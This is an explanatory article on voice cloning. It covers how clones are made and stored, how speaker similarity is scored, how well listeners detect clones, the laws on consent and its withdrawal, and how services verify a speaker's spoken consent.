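# Voice cloning: verifying a speaker's consent and honoring its withdrawal

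## How a voice is cloned and where the copy is kept

Voice cloning uses software to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person saying words they never spoke. The synthetic voice is called a voice clone. Earlier systems needed hours of recordings from one speaker, but current ones work from a few seconds, so a voicemail greeting or a short online video can be enough.

People who have lost the ability to speak can use a speech device that sounds like their former voice, as *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) and *Voice Cloning with Consent* (Hugging Face, 2025) both mention. Impostors can use the same tools. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to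 vote. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried it was fined $1 million.

Both cases use much the same technology but differ in whether the speaker agreed. A speaker who agreed can later withdraw consent, and the owner of a restored voice may one day want the service to stop using it. Whether the service can stop depends on what it has kept of the voice, which depends on how it made the clone.

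### From a recording to new speech

Zero-shot text-to-speech imitates a voice that was absent from the model's training data ("zero-shot" means zero training examples of that speaker). The user supplies a reference recording and a text, and the model returns the text spoken in the recorded voice. This doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training. The next customer uses the same weights with a different recording.

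The software first cuts the text into small units called tokens. It then converts the reference recording into a form the model can use, commonly in one of two ways. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that offers both. In the quicker method, a separate network called the speaker encoder compresses the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents who is speaking. The other method gives the model the recording and its transcript as an example to follow, which preserves more of the speaker's prosody, the rhythm and melody of their speech. Some systems combine the two methods. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting a video generator to clone voices this way, with one new layer and a short round of training.

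Next the model generates sound, often one slice at a time. Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, work with a mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each of 100 frequency bands, about 94 times a second. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the columns of the grid, and y for the text and the reference together. Models of this type treat the probability of the whole grid X as a product:

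p(X | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | x₁, y) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, y)

Every new slice therefore depends on the text, the reference and all the sound generated so far. VoxMel generates a coarse version of the grid this way, then fills in the fine detail. Finally, a vocoder converts the grid into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

Voicebox, a model from Meta, is instead trained to fill gaps in recordings so that the new audio fits both the transcript and the sound on either side. To clone a voice, the user supplies the reference recording as the surrounding audio and the new sentence as the text for the gap. Both models have a general ability to carry the sound of one recording over into new words, and neither contains a directory of people.

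In fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on one speaker, traditionally with hours of recordings, until the weights themselves produce that voice without a reference recording. The practical gap between fine-tuning and instant cloning has narrowed. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that offers both. It fine-tunes through an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged general model. Training an adapter takes about two minutes, and the result resembles the speaker much more closely than an instant clone does. Because the adapter is separate from the general model, an operator can delete it when the speaker withdraws consent.

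### Scoring a likeness

"Resembles" needs a number. The usual one is speaker similarity, the cosine of the angle between two speaker embeddings a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. For the toy embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1), the score is (2 + 2) / (√5 · √5) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have many more entries, 192 in some models and 1,024 in others.

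To turn a score into a yes or a no, an operator picks a decision threshold and treats every pair at or above it as the same speaker. Two errors are then possible. A false acceptance passes a recording by the wrong speaker, and a false rejection refuses one by the right speaker. Suppose a tester scores ten pairs of recordings from the same speaker and ten pairs from different speakers, with these invented results:

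- Same speaker: 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.54, 0.47, 0.38
- Different speakers: 0.52, 0.43, 0.34, 0.26, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

No threshold removes both errors, because the two groups overlap. One pair of strangers scored 0.52, while one true pair scored only 0.38. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. Here it is 10%, at a threshold of 0.45. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings against cloning, sets its threshold at the point where the two rates are equal. That point is convenient for comparing systems, but a higher threshold may well suit a service that checks consent, because a false acceptance lets an impostor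 clone a stranger's voice, while a false rejection usually means that the rightful speaker has to try again.

A similarity threshold applies only to the embedding model that produced the scores, because each model learns its own arrangement of voices and its training doesn't fix what a given score means. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured real recordings with one WavLM model. Pairs from the same speaker averaged 0.66 and pairs from different speakers 0.09, so a score of 0.5 points fairly strongly to the same person. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) used another WavLM model, whose default threshold is 0.86. With that model, clones of one person averaged about 0.7 against other people, so a score of 0.5 is low even for two different speakers.

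Mikheev and colleagues scored the same clones with three embedding models, always against the reference recording:

| Cloning system | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM-SV | Resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B | 0.674 | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| IndexTTS2 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| XTTS-v2 | 0.575 | 0.923 | 0.816 |

Even the order of the systems depends on which model measures similarity. IndexTTS2 comes first by two of the models and last by WavLM-SV. A claim such as "similarity 0.9" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model computed it and how pairs of real recordings score on that model.

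Similarity also doesn't measure whether people can understand the speech. To test that, testers run the output through a speech recognizer and compute the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "please call me back tomorrow" and the recognizer returns "please call me tomorrow", the rate is one in five, or 20%. On a standard English test, Guan and colleagues reach 1.15%. High similarity doesn't guarantee a low word error rate. The best model of Mikheev and colleagues scored higher on similarity than every rival but had a word error rate of 5.76%, against 0.74% for the larger Qwen3-TTS model.

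### How much audio a clone needs

Hu and colleagues advertise cloning from three seconds of speech. More audio improves the likeness, up to a point. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), researchers cloned 30 speakers, using progressively longer excerpts of the same recording for each speaker, and compared each clone with a separate real recording of the person. Average similarity rose from 0.378 with 3 seconds to 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. These figures may understate how much similarity is lost with a very short reference, because the system also received a speaker embedding that always came from the full 24 seconds.

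Human ratings of a clone's likeness change less with the length of the reference recording. Listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) scored likeness at 3.87 with 2 seconds of reference and 4.02 with 6, and extending it to 8 seconds added almost nothing. For Alania-2, Saygili and colleagues found that 20 to 30 seconds worked best. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) lengthened the reference from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Similarity of timbre (the color of the voice) stayed about level, while rhythm and intonation came closer to the speaker's own, with the best results at around 10 minutes.

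These systems and their embedding models differ, so the numbers can't be combined into one curve. Roughly, seconds of audio give a recognizable voice, half a minute gives most of the timbre, and minutes add the person's manner of speaking. Hugging Face points out that some systems can clone a voice from a single spoken sentence of consent.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, giving it only each speaker's first two short recordings. They then asked 304 people to listen to pairs of clips and decide whether the same person was speaking in both, without warning them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two people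 with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same person" to every pair.

Another 300 people heard single clips and labeled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. The participants had nothing else to attend to, and Barrington and colleagues expect people in ordinary situations to do worse.

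The difference nearly vanishes with more source audio. Lavan and colleagues made clones from about four minutes of speech per person, again with ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 50 listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. In a second, with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither gap was statistically significant. The team had first removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, including the real ones, which may have taken away a clue. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, breathing was the only feature whose use was associated with better judgments of voices. But breathing is hardly a dependable clue, because the weakest listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues relied on it as much as on inflection, and a careful impostor can also remove breaths from a clip.

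The largest recent test, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on the output of 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a similar 2021 study, but that average includes many older systems. They caught 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which an ordinary customer would use. Results for real speech changed more, with players recognizing it as real 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. People seem to have become more suspicious of everything they hear without getting better at spotting clones. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the players were volunteers, many of them young, and nobody controlled what headphones they used.

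Knowing the speaker does not reliably help people detect a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, most with accuracies between 60% and 80%, and cites one in which participants recognized a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. Training has had mixed results. Müller and Choong's players were told the right answer after every clip, and accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, although those who kept playing may have been better from the start. Brief training in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices without improving their accuracy. A cloning service therefore cannot rely on listeners to detect clones it should have refused to generate.

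### Where the voice stays

Once a service has cloned someone, the voice may remain in five places. A request to stop means something different in each.

- The reference recording. The operator can delete the file, along with any copies and backups. This does nothing to an embedding that the system has already computed from it, and anyone who holds another clip of the person can start again.
- The stored embedding, or the voice ID by which a hosted service calls up the clone. One "voice" may consist of several records: for each of Alania-2's two built-in voices, which are synthetic designs and belong to no real person, Saygili and colleagues keep a reference clip, an average embedding and a pitch range. Disabling the voice ID blocks new requests at once. The data behind it stays until somebody deletes that as well.
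- Fine-tuned weights. If the voice sits in an adapter, the operator deletes the adapter and the general model carries on. If the developer fine-tuned the whole model, the choice is to discard that version or to alter it by further training.
- The general model's training data. Here a person may have no voice ID and no account, and may not know that the recordings are there. The real speech behind Alania-2 came from YouTube audio, which the developers sorted into 19,969 clusters by speaker. The operator can remove a recording from the collection, but the finished model stays as it was.
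- Audio already generated. Withdrawal can prevent the next clip. It cannot call back an advertisement that has aired or a file on a stranger's phone. Generated audio can also feed other models: about 90% of Alania-2's training speech was the output of a larger speech model. Those voices were synthetic designs, but the same procedure with clones would carry a real person's voice into a new model without a single genuine recording.

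Of the remedies on this list, deleting training data achieves the least for a zero-shot model. Deleting a file does not change the model's weights, and retraining without the file would not help either, because the model does not need to have trained on a speaker to imitate them. Lertpetchpun and colleagues explain that this ability comes from a general representation of voices that the model built from all its training speakers together. Kim and colleagues tested VoiceBox on people absent from its training data, and the clones had an average similarity of 0.649 to the reference, close to the 0.66 average for two real recordings of one person on the same embedding model. When they retrained VoiceBox without ten chosen speakers, it still imitated those speakers nearly as well as before.

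So a lasting withdrawal has to act instead on the reference recording when somebody submits it, or on the model's weights. Both require the operator to still control the model. Hu and colleagues released theirs under a license that lets anyone download, alter and redistribute it, so a speaker who changes their mind cannot reach every copy.

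## What the law requires of consent and its withdrawal

A speaker who wants a clone stopped may have to rely on two kinds of law. Privacy law governs what a company does with the recording and anything computed from it, such as a speaker embedding. The right of publicity protects against unauthorized commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Is This Real?* (2026). A company with a signed privacy form still needs permission to sell advertisements in the speaker's voice, and that permission doesn't entitle it to keep the recordings forever. Neither kind of consent removes any duty to mark the audio as synthetic.

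### What counts as agreement

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action, so posting a video online is not consent to cloning. Under Article 7, a written request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from other terms, so a sentence deep in a user agreement is not enough. Article 7 also requires the company to tell people, before they agree, that they can withdraw their consent.

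Illinois has a stricter rule on the form of consent. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that wants to collect a voiceprint must first tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must obtain a written release. In 2024 the legislature amended the act to accept electronic signatures, which it defined to include "an electronic sound, symbol, or process" attached to a record and adopted with the intent to sign it. A recorded consent statement could arguably qualify if the service attaches it to the written disclosures. A recording on its own probably doesn't qualify, because the disclosures must still be in writing.

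California's concern is vague contracts. Since January 2025, section 927 of its Labor Code has made some digital-replica clauses in contracts for personal or professional services unenforceable. A clause fails if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to replace work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. (A missing description does no harm if the uses fit the original job.)
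- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

A clause fails only if it meets all three conditions, so a vague clause that a lawyer negotiated can still be enforced. The section also covers only new performances from 2025 onward. It matters most to a studio that hires a voice actor, and much less to a cloning website whose customers don't work for it.

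These laws call for different paperwork, but a service could meet most of the requirements with one consent request. The request would name the company and the uses, state how long the permission lasts and how to withdraw it, and collect a signature and a spoken statement. A tick-box marked "I have the rights to this voice" meets almost none of the requirements, since the person ticking it may not be the speaker.

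### The identity check is itself biometric processing

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, and the exception most useful to a cloning service is the person's explicit consent. A service identifies someone when it compares a speaker embedding with a consent statement to see whether the two speakers match, but not when it uses the same embedding to shape a synthesizer's output. The check that protects people from being cloned without consent may therefore carry a heavier legal duty than the cloning itself. A cautious service would ask for explicit consent to both.

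The Illinois act's rule on collection has no such purpose test, and the act doesn't define "voiceprint". A company must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act also forbids a company to sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from a person's biometric identifier, even with the person's consent. How much this matters to a cloning business depends on whether a court would treat the stored voice as a voiceprint and the sale of clones as profiting from it.

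Customers can use xAI's voice cloning feature only in the United States, "with the exception of Illinois", according to the company's *Custom Voices* documentation, last updated on October 15, 2026. The documentation gives no reason for the exclusion.

Safeguards against cloning a voice without consent may themselves require the speaker's consent. If a customer uploads a stranger's voice, the service has to compute an embedding from the stranger's speech to discover that the stranger never agreed. If that embedding is a voiceprint, Illinois requires the service to get a release from the stranger before computing it. A block list prolongs the problem, because the service must keep a biometric record of people who want nothing to do with it. It can get consent for that record from people who ask to be blocked, but not from people who have never heard of the service. An exemption for checks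 made only to refuse a clone would make the law easier to follow, but neither the GDPR nor the Illinois act expressly provides one.

### Rights in the sound of a voice

Copyright offers speakers little protection against voice cloning. A clone may contain no piece of any original recording, and under US law the copyright in a sound recording does not prevent anyone from making new sounds that imitate it. Speakers therefore rely mostly on publicity rights, and Tennessee rewrote its publicity rights law with AI in mind. The ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. Anyone who makes such a voice available to the public is liable if they know that the individual did not authorize the use. A speaker's notice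 of withdrawal could therefore matter a great deal, because an operator who has received it can no longer claim ignorance.

The act also imposes liability for distributing software or a service "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A website offering a menu of unlicensed celebrity voices clearly fits that description. A general speech model is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, the tool's main purpose must be *unauthorized* cloning, so a general model is safe. On a broad reading, producing individuals' voices is the main function of any cloning product, and each unauthorized use exposes the distributor to liability. A working consent check helps the developer on the narrow reading because it is evidence that the tool is not mainly for unauthorized cloning, and on the broad reading because it reduces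 the number of unauthorized uses.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the court applied older law to a commercial voice-cloning service. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, Lehrman for $1,200 and Sage for $400. The actors alleged that the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, and had told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research and told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. They also alleged that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

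In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge takes the complaint's facts as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what Lovo had done. The results were mixed:

| Claim | Outcome in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| False association and false advertising, under federal trademark law | Dismissed |
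| Copyright, for clones that imitate the actors | Dismissed |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed as the actors had pleaded it |
| Copyright, for use of Sage's actual recordings | Went forward |
| Breach of contract | Went forward |
| New York Civil Rights Law, for use of a voice in trade without written consent | Went forward |
| New York consumer-protection law | Went forward |

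The trademark claims failed largely because the actors' voices were the product they sold, not a sign of where another product came from. The New York privacy claim succeeded at this stage because Oetken read the word "voice" in the statute, which is much older than voice cloning, to cover a digital replica.

Lehrman and Sage had agreed to be recorded, and the buyers had paid them. The two complained that their recordings were used beyond the purpose they had agreed to. A cloning service that stores only that a speaker consented, and not for what purpose, could not tell a case like theirs from a legitimate one.

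In 2026, a Tokyo court considered the legal protection of voices in a case brought by Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026) reports that he sued TikTok in November 2025 over more than 180 videos from an account whose owner he could not identify. The account had more than 210,000 followers, and its videos used an AI voice very like his own to narrate trivia and urban legends. Tsuda sought the videos' removal under his publicity rights and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. TikTok argued that the narrator was a "generic male voice" and that the uploader had described it as AI trained on a friend's voice.

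The court dismissed the claim on September 30, 2026, because the uploader had deleted the account in May, while the case was running, and there was nothing left to remove. But it recognized, for the first time in Japan, that publicity rights can protect a voice. Presiding judge Aya Takahashi called the human voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", as quoted by the Associated Press in KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. She considered it appropriate to treat unauthorized use of Tsuda's voice as infringement where the user obviously intends to exploit its commercial appeal.

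It is less clear whether these videos crossed that line. The Associated Press account can be read as saying they did, but バスタ木工 (2026), in *津田健次郎さんが「生成AIによる声を模倣した動画」の削除をTikTok側に求めた訴訟、動画は削除済みとして東京地裁が請求棄却*, could not confirm any finding on this point. The safer reading is that the court accepted the principle Tsuda relied on but dismissed his claim.

An expert panel under Japan's Justice Ministry had taken the same view of voices in August, in a report that the ministry wants lawyers and businesses to use as guidelines, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026). *Japan government panel maps AI voice, likeness disputes under existing civil law* (Sekiguchi, 2026) says the panel's draft concluded that existing law can settle many of these disputes. The guidelines also allow for AI developers and providers to share liability with the uploader, depending on the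 infringement, according to 박 (2026) in *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*. All this helps people whose voices attract customers, but it does much less for a private person whose voice a fraudster clones to deceive their family, because publicity rights protect a voice's commercial value and theirs may have none.

The United States has no general federal right in one's voice. The NO FAKES bill (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would create one, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Under the version that senators introduced in 2025, a living adult could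 grant a license for at most ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses.

The bill then stalled. On September 30, the day of the Tokyo ruling, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to move it on the Senate floor, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator's objection can prevent the Senate from passing a bill without a vote, but the Senate can still take the bill up later, so NO FAKES remains a proposal. For now, an American speaker's rights depend heavily on state law.

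### Who must prove consent

TikTok's "voice of a friend" defense is hard for a speaker to rebut. The speaker can show that a clone sounds like them, but whoever made it has the recordings needed to establish whose voice was used. Proving that they never agreed is even harder, yet California courts require plaintiffs to show lack of consent in an ordinary publicity claim.

Save Our Voices Now (2026), a British campaign, calls on the UK government to make every person's voice their own intellectual property, to place the burden of proving consent "on the AI developer, not the individual", and to let UK courts enforce the right against any platform with UK users. There are good reasons for the second demand. A developer that obtains consent can easily keep proof of it, while a speaker who never consented has no document to show that. Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason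 to keep records.

Article 7(1) of the GDPR already requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, and Britain kept that rule after leaving the EU. The campaign would add a burden that applies even when the company relies on another legal ground or denies that the voice is the claimant's.

That last case is a problem for the proposal because people can sound alike. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues sometimes mistook two real speakers for one. A developer that lawfully recorded one actor has no consent form from another who sounds similar, and could defend itself only by revealing whom it recorded. OpenAI faced this in 2024, when Scarlett Johansson said that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded "eerily similar" to hers. The company stopped using the voice but said it belonged to a different professional actress, whose name it withheld to protect her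 privacy.

"The AI developer" may also be the wrong party. A hosted service sees each request and can demand consent, but the developer of a model that anyone can download doesn't know whose recordings people feed into it, and could meet a strict burden only by not releasing the model. Some people would welcome that result, but whether to restrict open models should be decided directly, not as a side effect of a rule on evidence. If every dispute starts from a presumption of wrongdoing, platforms will also tend to remove lawful speech that needs no consent, such as parody and news reporting, to be safe. A few senators have already raised First Amendment concerns about NO FAKES in committee, though they thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

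A two-step burden of proof would address most of this. The speaker would first show that an ordinary listener recognizes the voice as theirs, or that someone used their recordings. Whoever made the clone would then have to produce the consent or explain why the use needed none. A judge could examine the identity of a sound-alike actor in private. Like any burden of proof, this would not help the speaker when nobody can find the person who made the clone, as in Tsuda's case.

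### What withdrawal ends and what it leaves

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. A service that lets a speaker consent by reading one sentence into a phone breaks this rule if it demands a notarized letter to withdraw. The speaker is often not the customer, so someone without an account must also be able to withdraw. Article 17 requires the company to erase the personal data without undue delay if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. Article 12 normally gives the company a month to tell the person what it has done.

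Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing based on that consent unlawful. Suppose a narrator consents in January, a company generates an advertisement in February, and the narrator withdraws in March. Generating that advertisement was lawful, but the company may not generate another based on the old consent, and it has to erase the reference recording and the embedding unless it has another ground for keeping them. Storing and distributing the February advertisement in April is new processing that the old consent no longer covers, so the company needs another legal basis to keep the advertisement running.

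The right to erasure has exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defense of legal claims. The second probably lets a company keep evidence that the speaker once consented, which it may need if the speaker later sues over the February advertisement, but it is a weak justification for keeping a working clone. If the company has made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take only reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants it erased.

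Whether erasure extends to a model's weights depends on how the clone was made. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice cannot count as anonymous. An adapter trained on a single speaker is therefore personal data and must be erased unless there is another legal ground for keeping it. For other models, the board wants regulators to decide case by case, considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from them. A zero-shot model can imitate a speaker it never trained on, but it may hold none of that speaker's data to erase, because the ability to imitate someone is not obviously personal data.

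A paid contract can narrow withdrawal further. KSL reports that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals in 2025 that allow ElevenLabs to replicate their voices, and a buyer in such a deal is unlikely to want a license that the actor can cancel at any time. The GDPR allows for this to some extent. Consent is only one of six legal grounds in Article 6, and another covers processing necessary to perform a contract with the person. If a company relies on the contract from the start, withdrawing consent does not end its right to use the voice, and the actor has to look to the contract's terms on duration and termination. But the board's guidelines on consent forbid a company that relied on consent to switch silently to another ground once someone has withdrawn.

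Article 9 has no general exception for contracts. If the company also keeps a voiceprint to verify the actor, it still needs the actor's explicit consent for the voiceprint, and the actor can withdraw that consent while the license to the voice continues. The company therefore has to be able to delete the voiceprint without affecting the license.

American law has no general counterpart to Article 7(3). The Illinois act sets deadlines for destroying data but includes no express right to withdraw a release, and California's section 927 concerns whether a clause binds the performer at all. Once a license is binding, the contract mostly determines how long it lasts and the grounds for ending it. A speaker who grants a perpetual license to their voice, with a lawyer present and the uses spelled out, may well be unable to revoke it.

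## Spoken consent statements and what they prove

The law mostly leaves cloning services to decide how to collect a speaker's consent and prove it later. This is difficult because a service usually deals with a customer, who may not be the speaker. Ideally, the service would confirm that the person in the reference recording recently agreed to this particular clone, knowing its purpose. In practice, services accept anything from a ticked box to a sentence read live into a microphone.

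### A ticked box or a typed name

The easiest evidence of consent to collect is the customer's word. In ElevenLabs' customer guide *Instant Voice Cloning*, customers upload or record audio, name the clone, confirm "that you have the right and consent to clone the voice", and click Save. None of these steps requires the speaker to say anything.

Elsewhere on its website, ElevenLabs contradicts the guide, saying that instant clones, like its slower professional ones, include a "voice-captcha", a prompt that somebody has to read aloud. The guide probably describes customers' experience more accurately, since Barrington and colleagues made their 220 clones from existing recordings, which would have been hard if each speaker had first had to read a prompt. But the company may have changed the process since that study.

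A ticked box shows that whoever controls the account made a promise. If the promise was false, the service has grounds to close the account, and the speaker may have a better case against the customer. But the speaker may never have heard of the service. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies lacked basic steps against unauthorized cloning.

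A typed name is weak evidence of consent because anyone can type somebody else's name. Until September 2026, developers who used the programming interface (API) of Speechify, a text-to-speech company, could send a full name and an email address as proof of consent.

Asking users to read a script aloud doesn't help verify consent either, unless the service checks that the recording matches the script. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the advocacy group, describes tests of Speechify Studio, Speechify's product for people who make audio and video. Studio asked users to read a script aloud, tick a box and enter a name, but it accepted audio whose words did not match the script. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall. The group wrote the complaint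 to persuade regulators, but the test is simple and the result is hard to dismiss. A service can have an innocent reason to ask for a script, since varied text makes a better voice sample, but users will still tend to take it for a security check.

### A fixed sentence

OpenAI does listen to the answer. Its procedure for cloning from a recording has four steps:

1. The voice actor reads a set phrase, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. In English the actor says "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to OpenAI's making a synthetic voice model with it. The recording must contain nothing else, and any departure from the script makes it fail.
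2. The customer uploads the recording and receives an identifier for the consent.
3. The customer uploads a separate sample of the actor's speech, up to 60 seconds long, and cites the identifier.
4. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings have different speakers. Otherwise it creates the voice.

The speaker match in the last step is an old idea in the industry. In *Our Commitment to Consent*, Ahmed (2024) wrote that his company, Resemble AI, built its embedding model Resemblyzer for this purpose.

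A check of this kind can be written as two conditions. Let r be the consent recording, s the sample, p the required phrase and θ the threshold for speaker similarity. The service accepts the request if

transcript(r) = p and sim(r, s) ≥ θ

With a fixed phrase, p is the same for everybody and does not change over time. A recording that has passed once will therefore pass again later with any other sample of the same person that clears the threshold. Anyone with a copy of the file can present the actor's original agreement as if it were new, which security engineers call a replay.

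OpenAI limits the damage in other ways. Only eligible customers can clone from recordings, and they have to go through its sales team. An organization can create at most 20 such voices. A consent identifier from one project doesn't work in another, but the audio file behind it can still be copied across. OpenAI also deliberately lets one consent support several voices if the same actor is making several attempts. The actor can't tell from the consent sentence how many voices will be made. Nor can the actor tell who will use them, because the sentence names OpenAI and not the customer.

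Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* prescribes the same English sentence with Google's name in place of OpenAI's, so a recording made for one company should fail at the other. Customers cannot substitute their own wording. They supply the statement and a reference recording, each up to ten seconds long, and Google returns a "voice cloning key", a text string representing the voice, for the customer to store. In its instructions, Google asks for both recordings to be made in the same surroundings but does not mention comparing the speakers, though it may well do so. Google Cloud also restricts the feature, and customers have to request access.

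Some tolerance for transcription errors seems sensible when a service compares a speaker's words with the required consent phrase. OpenAI's English phrase has 21 words. If a speech recognizer got each word wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would transcribe the whole phrase perfectly in only 0.98²¹, or about 65%, of honest attempts, and in fewer for speakers whose accent or illness makes them harder to recognize. But a simple limit on the word error rate is dangerous. If the speaker says "I do not consent" in place of "I consent", the two extra words give an error rate of 9.5%, and a service that tolerated 10% would accept a refusal. A tolerant service should still insist on the words that carry the meaning.

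### Naming the speaker and the company

Microsoft's "personal voice" feature uses a template for the consent statement, with blanks for the speaker's first and last name and the name of a company. The speaker says they are "aware" that the company will use recordings of their voice to create and use a synthetic version. The customer types both names into a form, and they must match the recording. The statement must be in the same language as the training audio, and Microsoft uses the statement to verify that the same person speaks in both.

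The names make the recording much better evidence, because anyone who plays it later can hear who authorized whom. A customer that enters its own company name also can't use a statement made for another company. Naming the company matters in a case such as *Lehrman v. Lovo*, where the actors said they had not known which company was buying their voices.

Microsoft's instructions describe matching the typed names to the spoken ones but don't mention checking either against an identity document. The customer can also upload a statement recorded earlier, so the named company could make a second voice in June from a statement that the speaker recorded in January for something else.

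The wording is also weak because it only has the speaker confirm that they are aware of the plan. An employee might truthfully read the sentence while objecting to the plan. Microsoft requires explicit consent from the speaker, so it would be safer if the speaker had to say "I agree".

### A new sentence for each request

A consent challenge prevents simple replay by changing the phrase p each time. If a service built each phrase from six words, each drawn at random from a list of 1,000, there would be 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, possible phrases. The chance that an old recording contained the right one would be negligible.

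Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the challenge that its API now requires. When the speaker is ready to record, the customer's software requests a challenge and supplies the speaker's full name. Speechify returns a phrase and an identifier. The speaker reads the phrase exactly as it appears, and the customer sends back the recording, the identifier and a sample of the voice. Speechify then transcribes the recording, compares the transcript with the phrase, and checks that the same person speaks in the recording and the sample. It keeps the recording as the voice's consent record.

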